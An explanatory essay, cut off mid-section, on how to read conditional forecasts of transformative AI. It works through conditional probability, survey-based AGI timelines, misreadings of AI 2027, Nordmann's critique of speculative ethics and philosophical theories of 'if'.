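# Conditional forecasts of transformative AI: how to read, test and use claims of the form "if AI keeps improving, then..."

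## What a conditional forecast says and what it leaves open

A conditional forecast is a prediction about what will happen if some other event occurs. A farmer who says "if the drought lasts into August, the harvest will be poor" has forecast the harvest in a long drought but hasn't said how likely the drought is to last. Much of what researchers, company executives and economists write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) takes the same form, for example "if AI keeps improving, then it may become pervasive".

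The clause after "if" gives the *condition* (A), which logicians call the antecedent. Here, A is that AI keeps improving. The clause after "then" gives the *consequence* (B), or consequent, which is that AI becomes pervasive. The word "may" is part of neither A nor B. It shows how strongly the speaker links the two, and here the speaker claims only that B could follow from A.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if exponential progress in AI continues, it can only be a few years before AI is better than humans at essentially everything. In the passage, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he grants that this progress is "not certain" to continue but points to a decade-long track record in its favour. Nearly all the doubt in this wording is about whether progress will continue, and Amodei treats the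 consequence as close to settled if it does. The specimen sentence leaves doubt both about whether the condition will hold and about whether the consequence would follow, and anyone who wants to use it has to find out how much doubt there is about each.

### Three open questions

A listener who completely accepts the example sentence still does not know how likely AI is to keep improving, how likely it is to become pervasive if it does keep improving, or what the speaker meant by "may" and "pervasive".

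Someone who makes a conditional forecast has not said how likely the condition is, and readers can easily mistake that silence for confidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation study. They write that their analysis largely assumes that the current trajectory of investment and improvement will persist. They call that assumption uncertain and list what could break it: a technical plateau, bottlenecks in computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation. They do not work out the alternative in detail. Much of the study is therefore a conditional forecast, but a reader who skips the paragraph of the introduction that states the assumption could take it for an unconditional one.

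The probability of the consequence given the condition is a separate question. Customers have to buy the better systems, regulators have to allow them, and firms have to fit them into their work. Any of these steps can delay a technology's adoption for years, even while engineers keep improving it.

People also attach different odds to words like "may". The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* tabulates the odds that intelligence analysts gave for such terms. For "may", the most common answer was 50 percent, and 73 percent of the analysts came within ten points of that. Answers for "might" and "could" also centred on 50 percent, but with less agreement. A speaker who uses "may" to mean only "this is not impossible" will therefore leave many listeners thinking the odds are about even. People disagree more about vaguer phrases. Collins (2018), in *How likely is "likely"?*, quotes the story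 of a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent of the CIA asked colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

"Pervasive" is harder still, because it could describe several stages. Sarma and colleagues separate three: a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it; people use it in widely adopted products; and it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between these stages can be long. American manufacturing showed sector-wide productivity gains only two to four decades after it began to adopt electricity. The early steps can also be quick, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. AI is already pervasive if the word means that a great many people have used it, but whether it is pervasive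 enough to change national statistics is an open question. Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

### Forecasts, scenarios and "transformative AI"

An *unconditional forecast* is a forecast of the consequence that accounts for all uncertainty, including whether the condition will hold. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and other groups for both conditional and unconditional forecasts, and describes the unconditional kind as "all-things-considered". Despite its name, an unconditional forecast still depends on everything the forecaster believes about the world, but it doesn't assume that the condition will hold.

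A *scenario* describes a possible course of events, with or without a probability attached. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out three scenarios for the years to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth, and in the most extreme, growth reaches 15 percent a year. The researchers state that these are not predictions and give no probabilities, because the purpose is to let readers compare the results of different assumptions.

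*AI 2027*, a narrative that a small team of forecasters published in 2025, is closer to a prediction. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On the main points, such as when AI takes off, they wrote roughly what they thought most likely. But they also had to choose specific details that they thought unlikely. For example, Lifland recalls thinking there was perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that AIs would adopt the particular goals they have in the story.

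Lifland also describes how a scenario made up of the likeliest steps can be unlikely as a whole. If a drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, an author who writes down the likeliest course for each month will always leave it out. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of it happening at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three. This is one reason to distinguish scenarios from forecasts.

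*Transformative AI* is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky gave a short definition, AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and then a longer one that a system can meet in any of three ways:

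- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages.
- It is a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a change.

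Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other, so the meaning of a conditional depends on which one it uses. Under the short definition, "if transformative AI arrives, society will change enormously" is true by definition, so it is not a forecast. If the condition is instead the second item of the longer list, the same sentence is a forecast that could be false, because society might be slow to let machines do most jobs even when they are able to.

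Use of the term "transformative AI" has also drifted. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) applies it more loosely to AI powerful enough to bring a "qualitatively different future", while Sarma and colleagues report that modellers often define it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complains that most people who read the original definition take it to mean something much smaller, on the scale of the "fourth industrial revolution" that business people talk about. Muehlhauser's charts of human well-being show the first industrial revolution as a larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars.

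### Conditional probability

The probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability that B happens, supposing that A does. One way to get a feel for it is to think of different ways the world could go, what would happen in each, and how likely each is, a habit that *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) recommends to forecasters.

In an invented example with 100 equally likely futures, AI keeps improving in 60 and does not in 40. AI becomes pervasive in 30 of the 60. It also becomes pervasive in 4 of the 40, because firms and households keep adopting existing systems.

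| | AI becomes pervasive | It does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| AI stops improving | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

To find P(B|A), throw away every future in which the condition fails and look only at the top row. AI becomes pervasive in 30 of those 60 futures, so P(B|A) = 0.5. In general,

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

which here is 0.30 / 0.60. (P(A) has to be above zero, since nobody can take a share of no futures.) The bottom row works the same way: P(B|not A) = 4/40 = 0.1.

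The unconditional forecast P(B) counts all 100 futures. AI becomes pervasive in 30 of the futures where it keeps improving and in 4 of those where it stops, 34 in all. Written with probabilities, this is the *law of total probability*:

P(B) = P(A)·P(B|A) + P(not A)·P(B|not A)
= 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1
= 0.34

The law holds because A either happens or does not, so every possible future falls in exactly one of the two rows. P(B) is the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each row, so it lies between them.

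Readers can easily hear "given continued improvement, the chance is 50 percent" and remember "the chance is 50 percent", when the unconditional figure is 34 percent. They can also reverse the conditional. The probability that AI kept improving, given that it became pervasive, is 30/34, or about 0.88, not 0.5. A third mistake is to forget the bottom row, which covers the case where AI stalls. Someone who knows only that P(A) = 0.6 and P(B|A) = 0.5 can conclude only that P(B) is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on how likely B is if AI stalls. Speakers who offer an "if" rarely say what they expect otherwise.

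Molly uses the law of total probability to find out what experts believe. An expert might first put an outcome at about 10 percent, without much thought. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. Together, these estimates imply a 13 percent chance of the outcome. Molly does not force the two answers to agree. If thinking about the related event changed the expert's mind, that is a sign that the event matters to the forecast.

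### Why people talk about AI in conditionals

The conditional form separates a technical question from a social one. Karger and colleagues observe that debates about the economics of AI often mix three questions: whether AI's capabilities will advance a great deal, what will happen to the economy if they do, and what governments should do about it. A computer scientist may answer the first question well and the second poorly. Once a forecaster fixes the condition, readers can see which question people are arguing about. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. They still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and find 4 or 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Evidence that AI models are getting better would do little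 to change their growth forecast, since they already expect that progress.

Conditionals also let people who disagree about timing discuss effects. In an early survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts to assume that machines able to do most human professions would exist at some point, and then asked how soon machines far better than any human would follow. Experts could answer whether they expected the first kind of machine in 2030 or in 2130. The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty.

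If two people accept both conditional forecasts from the table, 0.5 if AI keeps improving (A) and 0.1 if it doesn't, but one puts P(A) at 0.9 and the other at 0.2, their unconditional forecasts are 0.46 and 0.18. The difference comes entirely from their disagreement about whether AI will keep improving.

However, this kind of agreement can be easy to reach. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the *AI 2027* team and two well-known sceptics of rapid change, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, agree that if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within a decade, things will not be normal. They define strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. This condition assumes so much capability, as well as deployment, that little remains to dispute about the consequences. The sceptics add that their own view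 would have failed if the condition were met. The main disagreement is about how likely the condition is, P(A), and agreeing on the conditional does not resolve it.

The remaining reason, a less creditable one, is that a conditional protects the speaker from being wrong. Suppose someone says "if AI keeps improving, then it may become pervasive". In 40 of the 100 futures in the table, AI stops improving, and the speaker can say that the condition failed. In another 30, AI improves and spreads, and the speaker was right. In the last 30, AI improves but does not spread, and since the speaker only said "may", these futures don't count against the sentence either. Lifland argues more generally that vague statements are more likely to be true, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth having even when it is improbable.

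*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a paper on how AI might erode shared knowledge, defends conditional forecasts by arguing that nobody can honestly reduce one to a slogan. That seems right about careful readers, and it is an advantage over a bare claim like "AI will take over everything". But the advantage depends on people repeating the "if" when they pass the forecast on.

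A reader of a conditional forecast first needs to work out whether the speaker is predicting or only supposing, what "if" and "may" commit the speaker to, and how to restate the claim so that it could turn out wrong. The next step is to estimate how likely the condition is and how likely the consequence is if the condition holds, then combine the two estimates. The reader can then consider what an action would change, how to test the forecast, and what to do in the meantime.

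## Telling a supposition from a prediction

An author who predicts that AI will keep improving needs to give readers evidence that it will, but an author who merely supposes it does not, because the question is then what would follow if it did. Readers can easily tell a supposition from a prediction in a single sentence that begins with "if". This gets harder over twenty pages, because authors often state the condition once, as Sarma and colleagues did in their introduction, and don't repeat it.

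### How an "if" goes missing

Writers often state conditions without the word "if", using "assuming", "given", "on current trends" or "barring a slowdown". A plain "would" can also signal a condition. "Such a system would replace most analysts" is about an imagined system, while "such systems will replace most analysts" is a forecast. A supposition has become a prediction if "would" changes to "will" from one paragraph to the next, or "if" changes to "when" or "as", without new evidence in between.

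In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) collected cases of suppositions being treated as predictions in writing about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. In a 1999 American government brochure, readers were asked to consider "the claim that nanobiology will enable people to live longer". The next sentence was that longer lifetimes "will mean more people on Earth", and the one after that was a question about how many people the Earth could sustain. In another case, James Wilsdon of the think tank Demos wrote about what happens "as" enhancement technologies move from science fiction into the laboratory, and eventually the market. Writing "if" instead of "as" would have left open whether they ever will.

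Trends are a more respectable way to lose a condition. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients had managed 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and could manage 40 about four years later. "Assuming a similar rate of progress", the minutes continue, a speed close to natural speech might be possible by 2020. Whoever wrote this neither claimed that the trend would hold nor questioned it. But readers who know Moore's law, the computer industry's long record of steadily packing more transistors onto a chip, will tend to take the assumption as a near certainty. Nordmann doubts that there was a trend to continue at all, since steering a device by effort of concentration may not be an early stage of transmitting thoughts. (Karl Popper had long before objected to social prophets who forget that a trend lasts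 only as long as the conditions behind it.)

### Nordmann's argument

Nordmann calls this pattern "foreshortening the conditional". An author suggests a merely possible technology in the first half of a sentence, then gives a consequence that needs attention now in the second. Immediate attention makes sense only if the technology is on its way, so readers who agree that it is needed start to take the technology for granted. What looked improbable in the first half then appears in the second "as something inevitable", although nobody has argued for it.

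Nordmann's clearest example is about life extension. He accepts as "true and perfectly legitimate" the statement that if we were ever able to conquer ageing, we would face the question of whether withholding immortality is tantamount to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who questions whether research can bring about immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. The accusation has shifted from people who might withhold a working treatment to people who only doubt that the research will succeed. A careful reader ought to raise that doubt, because it is about whether the condition will be met.

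The second version is Nordmann's own wording, though. The closest he comes to quoting a real advocate is a remark by Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for anti-ageing research, who sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. That remark is about the value of a working treatment and implies nothing about the odds of getting one. So the example is a caricature, but milder forms of the same slide are easy to find. Nordmann lists one about AI that moves from a possible development to a present need: if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, then "we need to adjust our criminal codes" to hold machines responsible.

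In a footnote, Nordmann contrasts these with a conditional that he thinks people handle well: if the planet keeps warming as it has been, the sea will cover the Netherlands within decades. People responded by asking whether there was reason to believe the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. Both questions are about the past and present, and Nordmann argues that only present conditions decide whether the "if" can come true. Foreshortening the conditional means, in part, skipping these questions. He also points out that, unlike forecasts of immortality, the warming forecast assumed no scientific breakthroughs or entirely new capabilities.

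"If AI keeps improving" falls somewhere between the two. Like the warming conditional, it starts from a measurable trend, but the improvement that matters most would bring capabilities that no system yet has. A reader can still ask the footnote's questions about what would keep the improvement going and who could slow it down.

Nordmann also complains that ethical concern is a scarce resource and that people should not squander it on "incredible futures" while actual developments need attention. His example is deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors use implanted electrodes to treat tremor or severe depression. In 2007 it was already changing patients' moods at the flick of a switch, while much of the debate was about machines that might one day read thoughts. He doesn't object to far-fetched suppositions as such. Philosophers learn from evil demons and brains in vats, he writes, because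 they take such cases seriously enough to think with them without believing them.

### What survives the replies

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the focus on speculation is a distraction. If ethicists avoided scenarios that seemed too speculative, she argued, science would advance without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. Roache thinks ethicists should concentrate on whatever does most to promote what is valuable, whether or not it is current or likely. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

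This is a good answer to the argument from scarcity. If attention is scarce, people should direct it where it does the most good, which may not be at current problems. How remote an "if" can be and still justify action now depends on the decision, but cost-benefit analysis multiplies the stakes by a probability, and foreshortening hides that probability. Roache notes Nordmann's complaint that speculative scenarios come to look more probable than they are, and sets it aside because it is not a compelling case against speculation. It is still a good reason not to write about scenarios in a way that hides how improbable they are. Anyone who weighs remote outcomes by their stakes, as Roache recommends, especially needs to know how remote they are.

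In 2010 Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, proposed that people stop speaking of "speculative nanoethics" and develop an "explorative philosophy" of nanotechnology instead. In a later chapter, *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, he argues that ethical judgements about future technology depend on assumptions about the future, so somebody has to examine how good those assumptions are. This leaves room for work on distant possibilities, provided readers don't mistake it for advice about a technology that is on its way.

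Later writers have mostly settled near this position. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* defends speculative work but asks scholars to be clear about where its value comes from and to avoid technological determinism, the belief that a technology will develop in a fixed way whatever people choose. According to *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, most designers of methods for studying the ethics of possible futures have acknowledged that early ethical reflection can become speculative. *From Nano to Quantum* reports that Nordmann and a colleague, Arie Rip, later asked for a "reality check" on technological promises before the ethical discussion starts, which is a more modest request than giving up on distant futures.

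Nordmann's diagnosis is sounder than his remedy, which is to turn away from incredible futures. Deciding which futures are incredible is itself a forecast, and Nordmann made one about AI. Nick Bostrom had argued that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption" that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as a slide from "we can't rule it out" to "it is as likely as not", and said the prospect "remains incredible". He was right that uncertainty does not make two outcomes equally likely. But Bostrom had concluded only that the possibility was worth considering, and experts now give it a considerable chance.

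Nordmann's second test of a reasonable extrapolation is whether the scenario is the stated reason for research that somebody is funding now. AI passes this test. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's chief executive has said the company is setting its sights on superintelligence.

### Dates with a condition inside them

Headline dates for advanced AI often carry a condition that readers don't see. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) is an unusually clear example because it gives the condition and its probability along with the date. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that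 outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Survey respondents estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists and, if that happens, the year in which it will. The median expert gave 80 percent and 2050. The superforecasters gave a similar probability and 2047. In the heading over these results, the institute writes that most of the experts think AGI will come this century, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". That year is the halfway point only among the futures in which AGI arrives this century, so the heading does not mean that experts see a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050, though most readers will take it that way.

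The law of total probability gives the missing number. Let A be "AGI arrives before 2100" and B be "AGI arrives by 2050". If A fails, B is impossible, so the second term of the law is zero and

P(B) = P(A)·P(B|A) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

A more doubtful reader who puts P(A) at 0.7 gets 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. The same multiplication works for the experts' other conditional estimates, 25 percent by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065.

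| Chance of AGI before 2100 | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | Year the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the condition ignored) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 2050 |
| 80% (the median expert) | 20% | 40% | 60% | about 2058 |
| 70% | 17.5% | 35% | 52.5% | about 2063 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 2100 |

The last column assumes that the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. All the figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts. Even for a panel that thinks the condition is likely to hold, the unconditional median is seven or eight years later than the headline date. Anyone who gives AGI less than a 50 percent chance of arriving this century has no median year before 2100. The 40 percent is also the figure to compare with Nordmann's "incredible", although Bostrom's human-level AI is not quite the same as the institute's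 AGI.

Other questions in the survey had no such condition. The institute asked when an AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and the median expert gave a 50 percent probability that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. That probability already accounts for the chance that this never happens, so it needs no correction. Two dates from the same survey can therefore mean different things, depending on whether the question set a condition.

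The large surveys of AI researchers set a broader condition, asking respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The resulting dates therefore leave out wars, pandemics and economic collapses that would halt research. A reader who sees a 10 percent chance of such a disruption, and thinks it would delay AGI past a given date, would lower a 50 percent chance of AGI by that date to 45 percent. However, it isn't clear whether a deliberate slowdown of AI would count as a disruption of science, so respondents may interpret the condition differently and answer different questions.

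### How readers took *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a story in which AI fully automates coding and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Many readers took this as a confident prediction. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive. Their modal (most likely) year had been 2027, and their medians were somewhat later.

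The mode and the median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029 and 9 percent in 2030, with the other 43 percent spread thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 23 percent. The total doesn't pass 50 percent until 2030 (the median). The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI probably won't arrive by the end of that year.

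Several news outlets made a related mistake when the forecasters published a new model. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, January 2026) lists errors in articles from the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". Some of the articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old modal year with a figure the new model produces from median inputs, and presented the difference as a change of mind. Some also credited Daniel Kokotajlo with dates from Eli Lifland's settings, which the model's website showed by default.

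The newspapers were right that both forecasters had moved their dates back. According to the clarification, between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035, a delay of about three and a half. A reporter who compares Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median will overstate his delay by a year.

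The forecasters bear some of the blame. They admit part of it, saying they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. It was also reasonable to read *AI 2027* as a forecast. Its introduction describes the story as a "best guess" and its goal as "predictive accuracy", but also warns that it depicts one of many possible futures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later graded it as a set of "concrete, falsifiable predictions". They found that the measurable ones had come true at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July. The story contains predictions, but a confident date for AGI was never among them.

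Another condition was missing from the group's forecasts, so the newspapers could not report it. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an August post from the organisation behind *AI 2027*, concedes that its forecasters had not made clear whether they were forecasting when AI milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nobody held AI back. Their published notes implied the first, but some of them were explicitly assuming the second. They decided to make all later forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible.

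Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The research organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the post's full title omits this condition: "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

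That omission is unfortunate, because the forecasters argue in the same post that it is "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially. They want the condition to go unmet, so their forecast is a warning of the kind that Nordmann approved of in the case of global warming. A reader who sees only the title misses the condition, which is the part that people could act on.

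Omitting the condition also changes the probability. Suppose a reader sees a 70 percent chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 if nobody slows AI down, a 20 percent chance if somebody does, and a 60 percent chance of no slowdown. The unconditional forecast is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The forecast falls from "likely" to an even chance, although the reader disputes nothing in the forecasters' model.

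### Isn't every forecast conditional on something?

A sceptic might say that this distinction is hopeless because every forecast supposes something. A forecast of next year's harvest, for example, assumes that no asteroid will strike. Molly Hickman, the forecaster discussed in the previous section, gives this objection some support, because she imagines different ways the world could go and makes a forecast for each. On this account, every forecast is made up of conditional forecasts.

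But Hickman then takes the weighted average, which does not suppose that any one of those worlds will come about. In an earlier essay, *Forecasting*, she warns against skipping this step. She thinks some people consider only the modal world, the one they find most likely and probably the first to come to mind. They give the chance of the outcome in that world instead of its overall chance, and on average they will lose points under a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Readers who took the modal year of *AI 2027* for the whole forecast made the same mistake.

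The objection is still partly right, since no list of worlds is complete and a forecaster can't put a number on every way of being wrong. Every forecast therefore supposes something, and forecasts differ usefully in which suppositions they state and which of those they give a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute stated its condition and gave it a probability of 80 percent, so readers can account for it with one multiplication. The AI Futures Project now states its condition without a probability. Readers have to supply their own, but they at least know that one is missing, which they could not have known before August 2026.

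Forecasters don't need to give a probability for every supposition. If an outcome can happen only when a condition holds, and that condition has probability p, leaving out the condition makes the outcome look 1/p times as likely as it is. If the condition is 99 percent likely, the exaggeration is about 1 percent and can be ignored. If it is 70 percent likely, the exaggeration is 43 percent, which is the difference between the 35 percent in the table and the 50 percent in the headline. A harvest forecast can leave out the chance of an asteroid strike, but a deliberate slowdown of AI is too likely to leave out of an AI forecast when the forecasters themselves are calling for one.

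### A reading test

Readers can tell whether an author is supposing or predicting by looking at the conclusion, which may be a date, a recommendation or an accusation. If the conclusion depends on an earlier "if" clause, the author should either repeat the condition there or give evidence that it will hold. An author who does neither has made a prediction without defending it.

In Nordmann's example, the accusation of complicity in murder fails this test because it depends entirely on research being able to defeat ageing. The accuser has dropped the "if" without arguing that research can do this. The November title fails too, since a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depends on nobody slowing AI down. The advice in the January clarification, that people should be prepared for AGI to arrive soon because it might, passes. It still stands if every mention of 2027 is deleted, because it needs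 only a chance of early arrival that is large enough to be worth preparing for. A reader who disputes the advice has to argue about the size of that chance.

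## What "if" and "may" commit the speaker to

An author who writes "if AI keeps improving, it will become pervasive" asserts something, even though they only suppose that AI will keep improving. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what such conditionals mean, and the same sentence about AI can have very different probabilities under their rival accounts. Replacing "will" with "may" weakens the claim further, so it is easier to start with the "will" version.

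### The material reading

In textbook logic, "if A, then B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case.

| AI keeps improving (A) | AI becomes pervasive (B) | "If A, then B" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true |
| yes | no | false |
| no | yes | true |
| no | no | true |

Logicians call "if AI keeps improving, it becomes pervasive" a *material conditional* when it means "either AI stops improving or it becomes pervasive". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, Philo of Megara proposed the material conditional in ancient Greece, and Gottlob Frege made it central to modern logic in 1879.

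The philosopher Dorothy Edgington rejects this reading, but her *Indicative Conditionals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives a good argument for it. Suppose a bag holds two balls, x and y, and all you know is that at least one of them is red. That is enough to know that if x isn't red, y is, because you have ruled out the combination in which neither is red.

The trouble starts when people are unsure, as they nearly always are about AI. Take a sceptic who gives AI a 10 percent chance of continuing to improve, and only a 20 percent chance of becoming pervasive if it does. The material conditional is true whenever A fails, and also when A and B both hold, so its probability is

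P(not A) + P(A)·P(B|A) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

On the material reading, the sceptic should be 92 percent confident that if AI keeps improving, it will become pervasive. Almost all of that confidence comes from expecting AI to stall. The opposite claim, "if AI keeps improving, it will not become pervasive", gets an even higher probability of 98 percent (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8).

Evidence that AI progress will slow also raises the probability of the material conditional, though it shouldn't affect a claim about what further progress would lead to. In the 100 futures of the first section, where P(A) was 0.6 and P(B|A) was 0.5, the material conditional has a probability of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Suppose the supply of chips then falters and P(A) drops to 0.2, but P(B|A) stays at 0.5 because nobody learns anything new about the effects of further improvement. The probability of the material conditional rises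 to 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

Paul Grice defended the material reading by arguing that a statement can be misleading without being false. If I know that John is in the pub and tell you he is "either in the pub or in the library", I have misled you, but what I said is true. Perhaps "if he isn't in the pub, he's in the library" is also true but misleading. Edgington (1986), in *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, answered with an imaginary opinion poll, in which people only report what they believe and needn't worry about being helpful. A voter who is confident that Labour will lose should say yes to "either Labour will lose or the next government will dismantle the National Health Service", but can sensibly say no to "if Labour wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service". Grice's explanation therefore works for "or" but not for "if". Edgington's reply is especially relevant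 to forecasts, because a forecaster is also reporting a belief.

The material reading still has defenders, including Timothy Williamson, who argued in 2020 that people judge conditionals by a useful but fallible rule of thumb, and that the truth table gives their actual meaning. In one of his examples, two engineers at a nuclear plant each see a different warning light connected to the same detector. When the detector works, both lights are red if the core is overheating and green if it isn't. When it is broken, each light is red or green at random. One engineer sees red and reports that if the detector is working, the core is overheating. The other sees green and reports that if it is working, the core is not overheating. Both have reasoned well, and a controller who trusts them can combine the two material conditionals and conclude that the detector is broken. In the same way, someone with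 two fully reliable sources, one certain that continued improvement would make AI pervasive and the other certain that it wouldn't, should conclude that AI will stop improving. But this only works for claims made with certainty or near-certainty, which are rare in AI forecasts.

### Supposing the condition

Frank Ramsey described a better procedure in 1929. When two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and neither is sure of p, they add p "hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and argue about q on that basis. Philosophers call this the *Ramsey test*. A reader can apply it to the AI sentence by pretending to have learned that AI keeps improving, then asking how confident they are that it becomes pervasive.

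Ernest Adams turned this into a formula in the 1960s. *Adams's thesis* is that people should accept "if A, B" to the degree P(B|A). For the sceptic that is 0.2, rather than the 0.92 that the material reading gives. Ramsey had remarked that "if p, q" and "if p, not q" are in a sense contradictories. Adams's thesis fits this remark, since the sceptic's confidence in the two conditionals is 0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 1. On the material reading, the values for the two conditionals add up to 1.9. Adams's thesis also gives the right result when news changes only P(A), because confidence in the conditional stays the same.

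Most people say there is a one in three chance that if a fair die lands on an even number, it lands on six. That is the conditional probability. The material conditional has a probability of two in three, because it is also true when the die lands on 1, 3 or 5.

Psychologists have tested whether people judge conditionals this way. Sikorski's *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals* (2022) reviews the experiments and finds the support weaker than most philosophers assume. Early studies mostly found that the probability people give to a conditional follows the conditional probability, but they mainly used conditions that make the consequence more likely. When Skovgaard-Olsen, Singmann and Klauer included conditions that make no difference or make the consequence less likely, people rated the conditionals far below the conditional probability. Sikorski's example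 is "if he smokes, he will not develop lung cancer", said of a man whose risk would be only 1 percent even if he smoked. The conditional probability is 99 percent, but the sentence still sounds wrong.

"If AI keeps improving, people will still use chatbots in 2030" is odd for a similar reason, since people will probably use them even if AI stalls. Igor Douven has proposed that a conditional is acceptable only if P(B|A) is high and also higher than P(B). Researchers disagree about whether this belongs to the meaning of "if" or only to what listeners expect from a helpful speaker. In either case, many listeners will assume that the condition makes a difference, and to check this they need the chance of the consequence if AI stalls as well. (A difference between the two chances would not yet show that improvement causes the spread.)

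### Lewis's triviality result

If a conditional is a statement about the world, its probability should be the probability that the statement is true. David Lewis proved in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976) that the probability of such a statement, written A→B, can't in general equal P(B|A), the probability of B given A. According to Schwarz, Lewis had himself suggested such an identity in an abandoned textbook from 1969.

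Alan Hájek later found a simple way to show the problem. Suppose there are only three possible futures, all equally likely: AI improves and spreads, AI improves and doesn't spread, or AI stalls. The probability that AI spreads, given that it improves, is 1/2. But any statement that is either true or false in each future has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so none has a probability of 1/2.

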